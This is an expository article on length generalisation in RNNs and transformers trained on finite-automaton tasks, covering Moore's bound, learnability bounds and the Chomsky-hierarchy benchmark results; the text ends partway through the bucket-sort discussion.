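# Length generalisation in neural networks trained on finite automata

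## Finite automata, state tracking and the networks trained on them

Length generalisation is a neural network's ability to give correct answers on strings of symbols longer than any in its training data. Researchers often study it with tasks that a finite automaton can solve. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states that reads a string, such as 1101, one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed table. These tasks are useful because researchers know the complete rule and can work out the right answer for a string of any length.

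### Finite automata

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of a finite automaton. An automaton consists of a set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of symbols it can read, a transition function δ, a start state q₀ and a set F of accepting states. The transition function is a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state. It recognises a set of strings if it accepts every string in the set and no others, and a regular language is a set that some finite automaton recognises. For tasks that need more than a yes-or-no answer, an output for each state replaces F.

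The smallest interesting example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) represent it as a machine with two states, 0 for "even so far" and 1 for "odd so far". Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, so δ(q, 0) = q, and reading a 1 switches it, so δ(q, 1) = 1 − q. On the string 1101, the machine starts in state 0 and is in states 1, 0, 0 and 1 after reading each symbol in turn. It outputs "odd", which is correct because the string has three 1s.

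A finite automaton's only memory is its current state. The parity machine is in the same state after reading 1101 as after reading 1, so it treats anything that follows in the same way. Finite automata cannot recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, because the machine would have to remember the first half of a string of any length, and a fixed number of states cannot distinguish all the possible first halves. Palindromes therefore sit above the regular languages in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them.

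The logician Stephen Kleene invented regular expressions, a notation for describing regular languages, to analyse the neural nets of McCulloch and Pitts, as Yang, Veseli and colleagues recount in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026). His analysis first appeared in a 1951 memorandum, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, which he published as a book chapter in 1956.

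### State tracking and its standard tasks

State tracking is the task of reporting which state an automaton is in after it has read a string. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes it informally as reading a list of updates to a world and then giving the world's final state. For parity, the world is a single light switch, where 1 flips the switch and 0 does nothing. The paper's more realistic examples include following the pieces in a chess game from a list of moves, evaluating a program, and working out who holds which coin after several people have traded. Yang and colleagues add the task of producing text in a format such as JSON, where brackets must be nested correctly up to a fixed depth.

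Four tasks recur in the experiments, and parity is one of them. The others are as follows.

Modular counting keeps a running total that returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, as a clock does. Parity is modular counting with two as that number. Delétang and colleagues use five in a task they call Cycle Navigation. The machine starts at position 0 on a ring of five positions, and the symbols 0, 1 and 2 mean "stay", "one step forward" and "one step back". The input 010211 takes it through positions 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the answer is 2.

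The flip-flop is a one-item memory. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, it has two states, 1 and 2, and three symbols: "write 1", "write 2" and a blank that does nothing. The state is always the last value written, so a solver that finds the most recent write can ignore the rest of the string. Parity also has two states, but a solver can't ignore any symbol, because changing a single 1 to a 0 anywhere in the string changes the answer.

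The permutation task (S5) asks for the order of five objects after a series of rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write each rearrangement as five digits that give the new place of each object. In 42315, the first object moves to place four, the fourth moves to place one, and the others stay put, so ABCDE becomes DBCAE. If the next symbol is 12534, the first two objects stay put, the third moves to place five, the fourth to place three and the fifth to place four, which gives DBAEC. There are 120 possible orders, so the automaton has 120 states. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always even or always odd. The task therefore contains a parity problem, and a solver that tracks only whether the total number of swaps is even or odd can rule out half of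 the 120 orders.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares tasks like these to statements in a computer program. The easiest kind sets a constant once and never changes it. A flip-flop overwrites a variable with a new value (x = 2). A counter changes a variable by an amount that depends on what it held before (x = x + 3). The permutation task swaps the contents of two variables. The ordering comes from a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965, which shows that every finite automaton can be built from flip-flops and indivisible reversible machines, much as a whole number can be built from primes. Counters with a prime number of states are among these indivisible machines. The permutations of three or four objects break down into such counters, but those of five objects contain an indivisible piece that is not a counter. This is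 one reason S5, the group of permutations of five objects, became the standard hard case. The other, which Li and colleagues take from work by Barrington in 1986, is that simulating finite automata in general can be converted into tracking permutations of five or more objects.

Experiments also differ in how often the network must give an answer. Delétang and colleagues require one answer at the end of the string for parity and Cycle Navigation, while Li and colleagues require the state after every symbol. The second method gives the network far more to learn from, since each training string comes with all its intermediate states.

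### Strings as functions on the states

So far the machine has read each string from its start state. It could read the same string from any other state, so each string defines a function that maps each state to the state the machine would end in.

For parity there are only two such functions, although there are infinitely many strings. The symbol 0 means "keep" and the symbol 1 means "flip". The string 1101 is flip, flip, keep, flip, which is equivalent to a single flip. The flip-flop has three functions: keep, set to 1 and set to 2. Liu and colleagues also represent these functions as matrices. A state becomes a column of 0s with a single 1, each symbol becomes a square matrix, and reading a string means multiplying the column by one matrix after another. The flip in parity is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its square is the identity matrix, which represents "keep".

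The functions can be combined in any grouping, provided their order stays the same. For example, the string 1101 from before can be split into 11 and 01. The first half is flip then flip, which is keep. The second half is keep then flip, which is flip. Keep followed by flip is flip, the same result as before. The second half's function can be calculated without knowing which state the first half leaves the machine in.

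The same thing holds with three objects, and here order matters as well. Let s swap the objects in places one and two, and let t swap those in places two and three. Starting from ABC, s and then t gives BAC and then BCA, whereas t and then s gives ACB and then CAB. Applying the string sts from left to right turns ABC into BAC, then BCA, then CBA. We can also combine t and s first. The pair ts brings the last object in any row of three to the front and moves the other two back one place. Applying s to ABC gives BAC, and applying the combined ts to that gives CBA again.

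Because the symbols can be grouped in any way, a string does not have to be processed from left to right. For eight symbols, neighbours can be combined into four pairs, the pairs into two groups of four, and those into the function of the whole string. This takes three rounds, and all the combinations within a round can happen at the same time. A string of 1,024 symbols takes ten rounds, compared with 1,024 steps for an automaton that reads one symbol at a time.

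### Recurrent networks and transformers

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each input symbol is represented as a list of numbers, called a vector, and the formula turns these vectors into a probability for each possible answer. Architectures differ in how they combine information from different positions in the string.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes one symbol at a time and stores its memory in a vector called the hidden state. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the update for the simplest kind as hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ), where xₜ is the vector for the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, U and W are weight matrices, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. A third matrix turns the hidden state into an output. The network uses the same matrices at every step, so it applies the same update to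 the fifth symbol and the five-hundredth.

Like an automaton, a recurrent neural network (RNN) computes its next state from the last state and the current symbol, but it represents both as vectors. Liu and colleagues therefore describe an RNN with fixed weights as an automaton with infinitely many states, which can simulate any finite automaton if its update is flexible enough to represent the transition table. Training may not find weights that do this, because the hidden state can drift through a continuous range of values, whereas the parity automaton has only two states. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) stresses that an RNN's output depends only on its current hidden state, so the network cannot go back to earlier symbols to recalculate an answer.

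Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in *Long Short-Term Memory*. It is a recurrent network with a cell state as well as a hidden state. In the now usual form, three gates control the cell state, each a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. IEEE's *Long Short Term Memory* explains that the input gate sets how much of the new input enters the cell, the forget gate sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate sets how much passes to the hidden state. This lets the network carry information over far longer stretches than simple RNNs usually learn to.

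*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, a network without recurrence that is built on an operation called attention. Each position i in the string has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. For each position i, attention computes a weighted average of the value vectors vⱼ at the positions j that i has access to. The better qᵢ matches kⱼ, the larger the weight on vⱼ, and the weights add up to one. A small network then processes the result at each position separately. Attention and this small network form a layer, and a transformer stacks a fixed number of layers.

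A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, which makes transformers fast on parallel hardware, but the number of layers does not grow with the string. Liu and colleagues note that a transformer may have as few as six layers and take in thousands of symbols. If such a transformer copied the automaton by carrying out one transition per layer, it would run out of layers after six symbols. If it solves parity on a string of 100 symbols, it must be combining them in some other way.

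Attention over a whole string does not by itself account for order, so the average over the symbols of 0111 is the same as the average over those of 1011. This does not matter for parity and modular counting, which depend only on how many of each symbol there are, but the flip-flop and the permutation task depend on order. Transformers therefore usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each symbol's place in the string, so that a 1 in the third place has a different vector from a 1 in the tenth. The encoding can be learned in training or fixed in advance, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Self-Attention and Positional Encoding* describes, and a common fixed version uses sine and cosine waves.

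Linear recurrent networks, a more recent family, keep a memory like an RNN's but update it by a linear map, which allows parallel computation.

### Training on examples

Training begins with random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. The trainer feeds the network a batch of strings and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answers a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The trainer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure with new strings many thousands of times. Training does not build in a transition table, and any weights that reduce the error on the training strings will do, so different seeds can lead to different solutions.

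The trainer draws the strings at random by a fixed procedure, such as choosing a length between 1 and 40 and then filling it with symbols. A test is in-distribution when its strings come from the same procedure, even if none occurred in training. Liu and colleagues ran such a test on 19 automata, including S5. They trained transformers on at most a million strings of 100 symbols and tested them on new strings of the same length. There are more than 10³⁰ binary strings of that length, so memorising the training strings could not have helped. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on every automaton.

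A test is out-of-distribution when its strings come from a procedure that yields strings which training produced rarely or never. For length generalisation, the relevant strings are those longer than the training range, meaning the lengths included in training. Liu and colleagues also changed the mixture of symbols while keeping the length the same. They trained parity networks on strings in which each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then tested them on strings in which 1s were much rarer or much more common.

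## Why short training strings do not settle which rule was learned

Any finite set of training strings fits more than one rule, because two automata can agree on every training string and still disagree on longer ones. A network would get the same training score whichever of the two it had learned. Researchers therefore train networks on strings up to one length and test them on much longer ones.

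### A machine that matches parity up to length 40

The capped counter is a machine that counts 1s up to 40. It has 41 states, numbered 0 to 40, and starts in state 0. Each 1 moves it up one state until it reaches state 40, where it stays for the rest of the string, and each 0 leaves the state unchanged. The machine outputs "even" in even-numbered states and "odd" in odd-numbered ones.

The capped counter keeps an exact count of up to 40 1s, so it gives the correct parity for all of the more than two trillion strings of up to 40 symbols, and for longer strings with no more than 40 1s. Once a string has more than 40 1s, the counter stays in state 40 and always answers "even", which is correct only when the number of 1s is even. The shortest string it gets wrong is forty-one 1s in a row.

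These errors are rare at first because a random string of 60 symbols has about thirty 1s and seldom more than forty. The table gives results for strings in which each symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Length of string | How often the capped counter is wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | never | 100% |
| 41 | 1 string in 2.2 trillion | almost 100% |
| 50 | about 1 in 430,000 | 99.9998% |
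| 60 | about 1 in 460 | 99.8% |
| 80 | exactly 1 in 4 | 75% |
| 100 | about 49 in 100 | 51% |

The figure at length 80 is exact because of a symmetry. Swapping the 0s and 1s in any string of 80 symbols with an odd number of 1s gives another string with an odd number of 1s. One of the two strings has at most 39 of them and the other has at least 41. The capped counter is therefore wrong on half of the strings with an odd count, or a quarter of all strings. As strings get longer, its accuracy approaches 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

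Suppose a network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols learns the capped counter instead of parity. A test on 1,000 strings of length 60 would produce about two errors, which look like noise in a network that has otherwise learned parity. At length 50, even 10,000 strings would probably produce none. The failure becomes obvious only at about twice the training length. Even that length is not always enough, since a counter capped at 400 would be more than 99.99 per cent accurate at length 700 and then drop to 75 per cent at length 800. A length test therefore has to go far beyond the training range, and a high score slightly beyond it is weak evidence that the network learned parity.

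The capped counter fails only on strings with too many 1s, so length matters only because longer strings usually have more of them. If four symbols in five were 1s, the counter's accuracy would already be about 50 per cent at length 60. At length 40, a counter capped at 30 is wrong on only about one random string in 3,800, so a training set of 1,000 such strings would probably contain no counterexample. A network could fit that training set perfectly with a rule that fails on other strings of the same length.

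The capped counter is an invented example, but trained transformers do learn similar solutions. These solutions count the 1s and then convert the count into an answer, and the conversion can fail for counts that did not appear in training.

### Moore's bound

Two automata with m and n states that accept different languages must disagree on some string of length at most m + n − 2. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, call this a folk theorem and give a full proof. The proof sorts states into ever finer groups, a method that Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010), in *Minimization of automata*, credit to Edward Moore. In 1956 Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs.

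The proof pools the m + n states of the two machines and divides them into two groups by their answer, yes or no. In each round that follows, two states in the same group are separated if some symbol takes them to different groups. After k rounds, two states share a group only if no string of up to k symbols gives them different answers.

If a round splits no group, no later round will, because each round depends only on the groups the previous one left. So the number of groups grows by at least one each round until the splitting stops. It starts at two and can't exceed m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds split a group. If the two start states still share a group after that many rounds, no string of any length can separate them.

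For parity and the capped counter, the pool has 2 + 41 = 43 states. The "even" group starts with parity's even state and the counter's states 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 40. The first round splits off state 40, because a 1 keeps it in the "even" group and takes every other member to the "odd" group. The second round splits state 39 from the "odd" group, because a 1 takes it to state 40, which now has its own group. Each later round splits off the next state down, until round 41 separates state 0 from parity's even state. These are the two start states, so the shortest string that distinguishes the machines has 41 symbols, which matches the formula: 41 + 2 − 2 = 41. Therefore, no machine with 41 states or fewer can match parity on all strings up to a greater length than the capped counter does, unless it is equivalent to parity.

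A cruder bound comes from running the two machines side by side and tracking the pair of states they are in. There are mn possible pairs, and the shortest string on which the machines disagree never repeats a pair, so its length is at most mn − 1, or 81 here. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues compare the two bounds in *Remarks on Separating Words* (2011) and note that m + n − 2 is the best possible. Bordais and Neider show why with machines that read only one symbol, so strings differ only in length. For example, a five-state machine can accept only length 3, while a seven-state ring accepts lengths 3, 10, 17 and so on. They first disagree at length 10, which is 5 + 7 − 2.

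Most automata are much easier to tell apart. Berstel and colleagues report that few automata with n states need more than about log n rounds of refinement, and they call the ones that need the maximum "slow". The capped counter is an extreme case. But training keeps the rules that fit the short strings, so it selects for exactly the unusual automata that first differ from the target on long strings.

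Moore's bound also requires a limit on the number of states in both machines. Parity needs only two, but the experimenter usually has no useful limit for the trained network. A recurrent network whose hidden state is ten 32-bit numbers can in principle be in 2³²⁰ different states, so the bound would require strings far too long to test. Without a limit on the states, no training range can rule out every other rule, because a machine that counts ones up to the longest training length and no further always fits the data too.

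### How long the training strings must be

Moore's bound also applies to a learning problem. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025), a learner sees an unknown rule's answer for every string of length up to N. It succeeds only if it then names a rule that gives the same answers at every length. The smallest N that lets it succeed is called the length complexity.

Work by E. Mark Gold in 1967 implied that, under mild conditions, training on strings up to some length N is always enough to identify the true rule. If a computer can list all the candidate rules, a learner can go down the list and return the first one that fits the data. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true rule fails on some string, so the learner settles on the true rule once the training strings are long enough. This argument gives no bound on N, so the strings needed could be impractically long.

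Chen and colleagues order the list by complexity, so the learner returns the simplest rule that fits. They measure an automaton's complexity by its number of states, and they prove that strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough to learn any automaton with c states. The learner never returns an automaton with more states than the true one, so both have at most c states. By Moore's bound, if the two differ, they differ on some string of length at most 2c − 2.

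Parity has two states, so this learner needs only the seven strings of length up to 2, including the empty string. If the true rule were the capped counter, the guarantee would require strings of length up to 80. Given only strings of up to 40 symbols, the learner would wrongly return parity, which has fewer states and fits all the data. No other learner could get both cases right, because the training data would be identical whichever rule was true. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that no learner can succeed on every candidate rule if two of the candidates first differ on strings longer than any in the training data.

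Which rule a learner picks depends on its bias among the rules that fit the training strings, so the seven strings are enough for one learner, while two trillion are not enough for another that is biased towards the capped counter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their learner is an idealisation, since finding the smallest automaton that fits is computationally intractable in general and gradient-based training does something different. Recurrent networks do sometimes end up with a small automaton, by merging internal states that require the same answers. The length test is a way to investigate whether a given network has done so.

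A learner also can't tell from the data alone when it has seen enough. Chen and colleagues show that this holds even when the true rule accepts only finitely many strings, because there might always be another accepted string at the next length. For automata, the learner can tell once it has an upper limit on the complexity of the true rule, just as Moore's bound requires a limit on the number of states.

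### Rules with no computable bound

For some kinds of rule, no formula like 2c − 2 gives a sufficient training length. Chen and colleagues show that a computable bound on this length exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions give the same rule. One direction follows because an algorithm could use the bound to compare two rules on all strings up to that length, and rules that agreed on those strings would be the same. No such algorithm exists for context-free grammars, which can describe palindromes and other languages beyond finite automata. Each grammar still has a sufficient training length, but no computable function of the grammar's size bounds it.

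Transformers raise the same problem. Researchers often use C-RASP, a small formal language of counting operations that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, to describe what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier positions have some property, add and compare such counts, and then count positions again using the results. Each level of counting corresponds roughly to one transformer layer. Chen and colleagues found computable bounds on the string length needed to identify the rule for simple one-layer programs and for a restricted set of two-layer programs. For the one-layer programs, this length grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program.

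*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) then proved that no computable length generalisation bound exists for C-RASP in general, even with two layers. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether an equation such as x² + y² = z³ has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such algorithm exists.

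A solution to an equation can be written as a string in which the number of times each letter occurs is the value of a variable. To check a multiplication x · y = z, a program accepts only strings with a certain pattern. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string starts with xx and then repeats the block zz y z′z′ y′ three times, so it contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The marked letters z′ and y′ let the program check the pattern by counting alone. For instance, at every y, the number of z's so far must exceed the number of z′'s by exactly the number of x's. Any equation breaks down into additions, multiplications and constants, so there is a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts some string if the equation has a solution and no string otherwise.

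If there were a computable length bound, one could decide whether the equation has a solution by checking whether the program accepts any string up to that length. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for every equation, so no such bound exists. The same holds for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because they recognise the same languages as C-RASP. This is consistent with the earlier two-layer bound because the programs that Chen and colleagues studied lack constant offsets, such as a check that the number of a's exceeds the number of b's by at most four. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that without these offsets the programs can't recognise brackets nested up to a fixed depth.

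They suggest that this may help explain why transformers often work on strings somewhat longer than those in training, then do worse as length increases. That explanation goes further than the proof, which is about the worst case over all programs of a given size. Many pairs of rules differ on short strings. The proof does rule out a general formula that takes the size of such a transformer and returns a training length that is always enough.

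### Difference automata

The training length needed to determine the rule is bounded if the transformer rounds every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention. Such a transformer can count only up to some threshold. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the necessary training length is, in the worst case, exponential in the size of the transformer. Their example is the set of strings with at least 2ᵖ a's, which a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise. With p = 20, a learner would need training strings of more than a million symbols to distinguish this rule from one that rejects every string.

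In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study how the length and number of training strings affect generalisation in fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. They compare a "teacher", a transformer that computes the true rule, with a "student", the transformer that training produces. From the two they build a finite automaton, called the difference automaton, that reads a string, enters a disagreement state when the teacher's and student's outputs first differ, and stays there.

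In a small example, the teacher transformer outputs 1 once the string has begun with a and later contained a b, while the student transformer also requires another a after the b. If the first symbol is b, neither transformer will ever output 1, so the difference automaton moves from its start state to one where they always agree. If the first symbol is a, the automaton moves to a different state and stays there through any further a's until the first b, when the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. The shortest string on which their outputs differ is therefore ab.

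The automaton in this example never returns to a state it has left, and neither does any other difference automaton for such transformers. This is because once a new kind of information has entered the record of earlier positions that attention draws on, later symbols can't remove it. Each symbol therefore either leaves the automaton in its current state or moves it forward, and the number of forward moves is limited. Let C be an upper limit on that number. If any string reaches the disagreement state, a string of at most C symbols does too, because one can delete every symbol that leaves the state unchanged. So if the student agrees with the teacher on all strings up to length C, it agrees with the teacher on all strings.

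A large enough fixed-precision transformer can compute the capped counter exactly, because the counter only moves forward and such a transformer can count to 40. Parity's machine can switch back and forth between its two states indefinitely, and no fixed-precision transformer of this kind can compute parity at all lengths. A transformer in this class that classifies every string up to length 40 correctly must therefore have learned a rule other than parity, however many of those strings it was trained on.

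### A few long strings or many short ones

In practice, a training set is a sample of strings and may miss the informative ones. Henry and colleagues calculate the effect for random strings over an alphabet of s symbols. In the worst case, only one symbol in s moves the difference automaton forward, and a string must contain at least C of these symbols to guarantee that the automaton has reached a state it never leaves. Let a be the probability that a random string of length K contains at least C of them. For N training strings, the student's error rate on strings of length K or more is, with high probability, at most a constant times B/(N · a), where B grows with the size of the networks. Doubling N lowers this bound as much as doubling a, but string length can change a by a far larger factor.

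With two symbols and C = 20, for example, a random string of length 20 makes all twenty moves with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. At length 40 the probability is at least one half, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of more than 500,000. Further length can at most double the probability, so additional strings are more useful beyond this point. For a training set with a fixed total number of symbols, Henry and colleagues give a formula for a nearly optimal string length, which is 69 symbols in this example.

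The calculation covers two idealised learners. One returns any transformer that fits the training data, and the other tries random weights until one setting fits. To see whether ordinary training gives similar results, Henry and colleagues trained transformers by a standard gradient method on three families of tasks. In the first, the network must decide whether a string of a's and b's starts with a and contains at least k alternating blocks. In the second, it must decide whether all k letters of an alphabet have appeared. In the third, it must report at each position which letters have followed the current one earlier in the string. The researchers used ten seeds for each configuration, discarded every run that did not fit its training data perfectly, and tested the rest. For the comparison of string length and number of strings, the test strings were five times as long as the training strings.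 A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every scored position.

Tasks with a larger k required longer strings and more of them, as the theory predicts. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings the networks needed. On the task with a 15-letter alphabet, a few long strings could give better accuracy than many short ones with the same total number of symbols. The bounds grow with the size of the student, but its size made little difference in the experiments. This suggests that ordinary training is less likely to produce a complicated rule than the worst case allows.

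These experiments support the shape of the trade-off but not any particular threshold. The limit C depends on how many different values a number in the network can take, and for 32-bit arithmetic it is far too large to guide the choice of training length. The theory also omits positional encodings, which can themselves cause failures on longer strings.

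## The standard length test and the Chomsky hierarchy

No theorem gives a practical training length for a real network, so researchers pick one by convention. Many train on strings of up to 40 symbols and test on strings of up to 500. Delétang and colleagues used these lengths to test whether the Chomsky hierarchy can predict which networks will generalise to the longer strings.

### A ladder of memory types

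Noam Chomsky described the hierarchy in 1956. Fitch and Friederici (2012) explain in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* that every machine in the hierarchy has a finite automaton at its core, and that the machines differ in their extra memory. Each level includes all the languages of the levels below it.

Regular languages are at the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, where the machine has no memory beyond its states. One example is the set of strings with one or more 0s followed by one or more 1s, such as 00011. The machine only has to track whether it has reached the 1s yet.

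The task is harder if the number of 0s must equal the number of 1s, as in 000111. Once there are more 0s than the automaton has states, two different counts must share a state, so the automaton can no longer tell them apart. The next level of the hierarchy adds a stack, a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible. Fitch and Friederici compare it to the trays in a cafeteria. The machine adds a symbol for each 0, removes one for each 1, and accepts if the stack is empty exactly when the string ends. A stack can also check palindromes, because it returns the first half of the string in reverse order. Languages that a machine with a stack can recognise are called context-free.

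A machine with only a stack can't check whether a string consists of the same word twice, as in 011011, because the first 011 comes off the stack backwards. The machine needs a tape, on which it can move back and forth and read or write at any position. At the third level of the hierarchy, the context-sensitive languages, the length of the tape is bounded by the length of the input.

The highest level of the hierarchy requires a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape. One language at this level is the set of descriptions of Turing machines that eventually stop. A Turing machine can recognise this language by simulating the described machine and accepting if the simulation ends, but the simulation may need any amount of tape. Delétang and colleagues left this level out because a benchmark can only contain tasks that finish in a reasonable time.

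### Fifteen tasks and 20,910 networks

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. Four of the tasks are regular, four need a stack and seven need a tape.

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings. To learn this kind of task, a network needs examples of strings both inside and outside the language, but no general method exists for choosing a finite set of outside examples that is enough to teach the difference. Delétang and colleagues therefore used transduction, in which the network reads an input string and produces an output string. A task's level in the hierarchy then depends on the memory needed to compute the output. For example, the inputs and outputs of the reversal task can each be any string of a's and b's, so both languages are regular, but computing the reversal requires a stack.

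The input ends with one blank symbol for each symbol of the answer. To reverse 011, a network reads 011 followed by three blanks and outputs 1, 1 and 0 at the blanks, so it has read the whole string before it has to answer. In about half of the tasks, including all four regular ones, the answer is a single symbol.

Each training step used 128 newly generated strings of a single length, chosen uniformly from 1 to 40, and training lasted a million steps. The test covered lengths 41 to 500, and the score was the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over those lengths. A network that works only slightly beyond the training range is therefore unlikely to score well. On a task with two possible answers, a network that was perfect up to length 80 and guessed after that would score about 54 per cent.

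Delétang and colleagues used ten seeds and three learning rates for each task and architecture, and for transformers they also tried five options for positional encoding, including none. They reported the best run rather than the average, so the result is the best of 30 runs for a plain RNN or LSTM and the best of 150 for a transformer. This was because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the right rule at all, though the best run doesn't show how often it does. They counted a score of 90 per cent or more as success.

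The RNN and LSTM had hidden states of 256 numbers, and the transformer had five layers and could attend to the whole string at once. Two other networks added external memory to the RNN, one a stack and the other a tape. At each symbol, the RNN with a stack applies a weighted mixture of adding an item, removing one and leaving the stack alone. Gradient-based training can improve this mixture because it changes smoothly with the network's weights.

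### Results on the regular tasks

Two of the regular tasks are parity and Cycle Navigation, the five-position counter. The third is simple modular arithmetic, in which the network evaluates an expression such as 1 + 2 − 4 modulo 5. The answer here is 4, because −1 is equivalent to 4 modulo 5. An automaton with five states can do this by keeping the running result. In the fourth task, even pairs, the network reports whether the total number of occurrences of ab and ba in a string is even.

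| Task | Chance | RNN, best run | LSTM, best run | Transformer, best run | Transformer, mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 67.7 |
| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 50.4 |
| Cycle Navigation | 20 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 33.9 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 20 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 23.1 |

The RNN and LSTM performed as the hierarchy predicts for networks with a finite memory, and each averaged at least 90 per cent on every one of the four tasks. The transformer passed only the even pairs task.

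Even pairs can be solved without counting, because the answer is "even" exactly when the first and last symbols are the same. Each change of letter switches between a and b, so a string ends on the letter it started with only after an even number of changes. For example, aabba changes twice, from a to b and back to a. Attention can fetch the first and last symbols directly, however far apart they are. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, proved that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve even pairs, although their theorem covers only the lengths in the training data.

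In parity, by contrast, the answer depends on every symbol. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by memory, and both tasks are on the same level because an automaton needs only a few states for either. The ranking does not account for how many symbols the answer depends on, which makes a large difference to a transformer.

The transformer's 61.9 on Cycle Navigation is well above chance, and Delétang and colleagues looked at the attention weights to see why. The network spread its attention evenly over the symbols of each kind, which gave it each symbol's share of the string instead of its count. One more step forward changes that share by 1/20 in a string of 20 symbols but only by 1/500 in a string of 500. At length 20, the network's final activations formed five separate clusters, one for each answer, but the clusters moved closer together as the strings got longer.

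Larger networks and more data did not raise the parity score, which stayed between 49.9 and 52.0 when Delétang and colleagues trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for up to ten million steps. They concluded that scaling alone would not move a transformer up the hierarchy. The experiment used only relative positional encodings, so it is evidence about one family of transformers under one training procedure.

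### Tasks that need a stack or a tape

The other eleven tasks include reversing a string, writing it twice ("duplicate string"), moving the symbols in odd-numbered places ahead of the rest ("odds first"), and finding a hidden symbol in a string that contains the same word twice ("missing duplicate").

| Memory needed | Tasks | Networks scoring at least 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | Reverse string, stack manipulation, arithmetic with brackets | RNN with a stack, RNN with a tape |
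| Stack | Solve an equation | None |
| Tape | Duplicate string, missing duplicate, odds first, binary addition | RNN with a tape |
| Tape | Bucket sort | LSTM, transformer |
| Tape | Binary multiplication, square root | None |

Most of this fits the hierarchy. The plain RNN failed all eleven tasks, a stack was enough for three of the four stack tasks, and a tape was enough for those three and for four of the seven tape tasks. The networks also used their memory as expected. In reversal, the RNN with a stack added every symbol to the stack until the first blank, then removed one for each output symbol. In arithmetic with brackets, it stored the running result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed. It did not use the stack on parity, which does not require one.

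One plausible reason the networks failed to solve equations is that the right-hand side comes only at the end, so they must track every possible value of the unknown at once. A plausible reason they failed at multiplication is that it takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the length, while these networks do a fixed amount of work per symbol. Even where a memory made success possible, training often failed to produce a network that succeeded. The RNN with a tape scored 100 on binary addition in its best run but averaged 74.3.

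The training range also mattered. The RNN with a stack failed to generalise on reversal when the training strings had fewer than ten symbols. Delétang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised a lookup table for the short strings.

Another network, an RNN with a stack that can follow several possible courses of action at once, scored 100 on missing duplicate, a tape task. It still solved the task after the researchers cut the stack down to a single cell. They conjecture that it stored the information it needed as a blend of values in that cell.

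Researchers still use the benchmark. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) kept the 15 tasks and the lengths but required an average accuracy of 99 per cent across three seeds to count a task as solved. Their network moves counters that run in cycles, and it can look up what it recorded the last time a counter had its current value. For reversal, a counter goes up by one for each symbol the network reads and down by one for each symbol it outputs, so the network finds the right record for each output. The network solved nine tasks, five of which no LSTM or transformer that they trained solved. Those five include reversal, duplicate string and binary addition. None of the 19 transformer runs that fitted the training lengths passed at longer ones.

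### Counting and the two misfits

Bucket sort is the clearest exception to the hierarchy. The network must sort a string of digits from 0 to 4, so 421302214 becomes 011222344. The LSTM scored 99.3 and the transformer 91.9, while the RNN with a tape, the only one of the three with the right kind of memory, scored 70.7.

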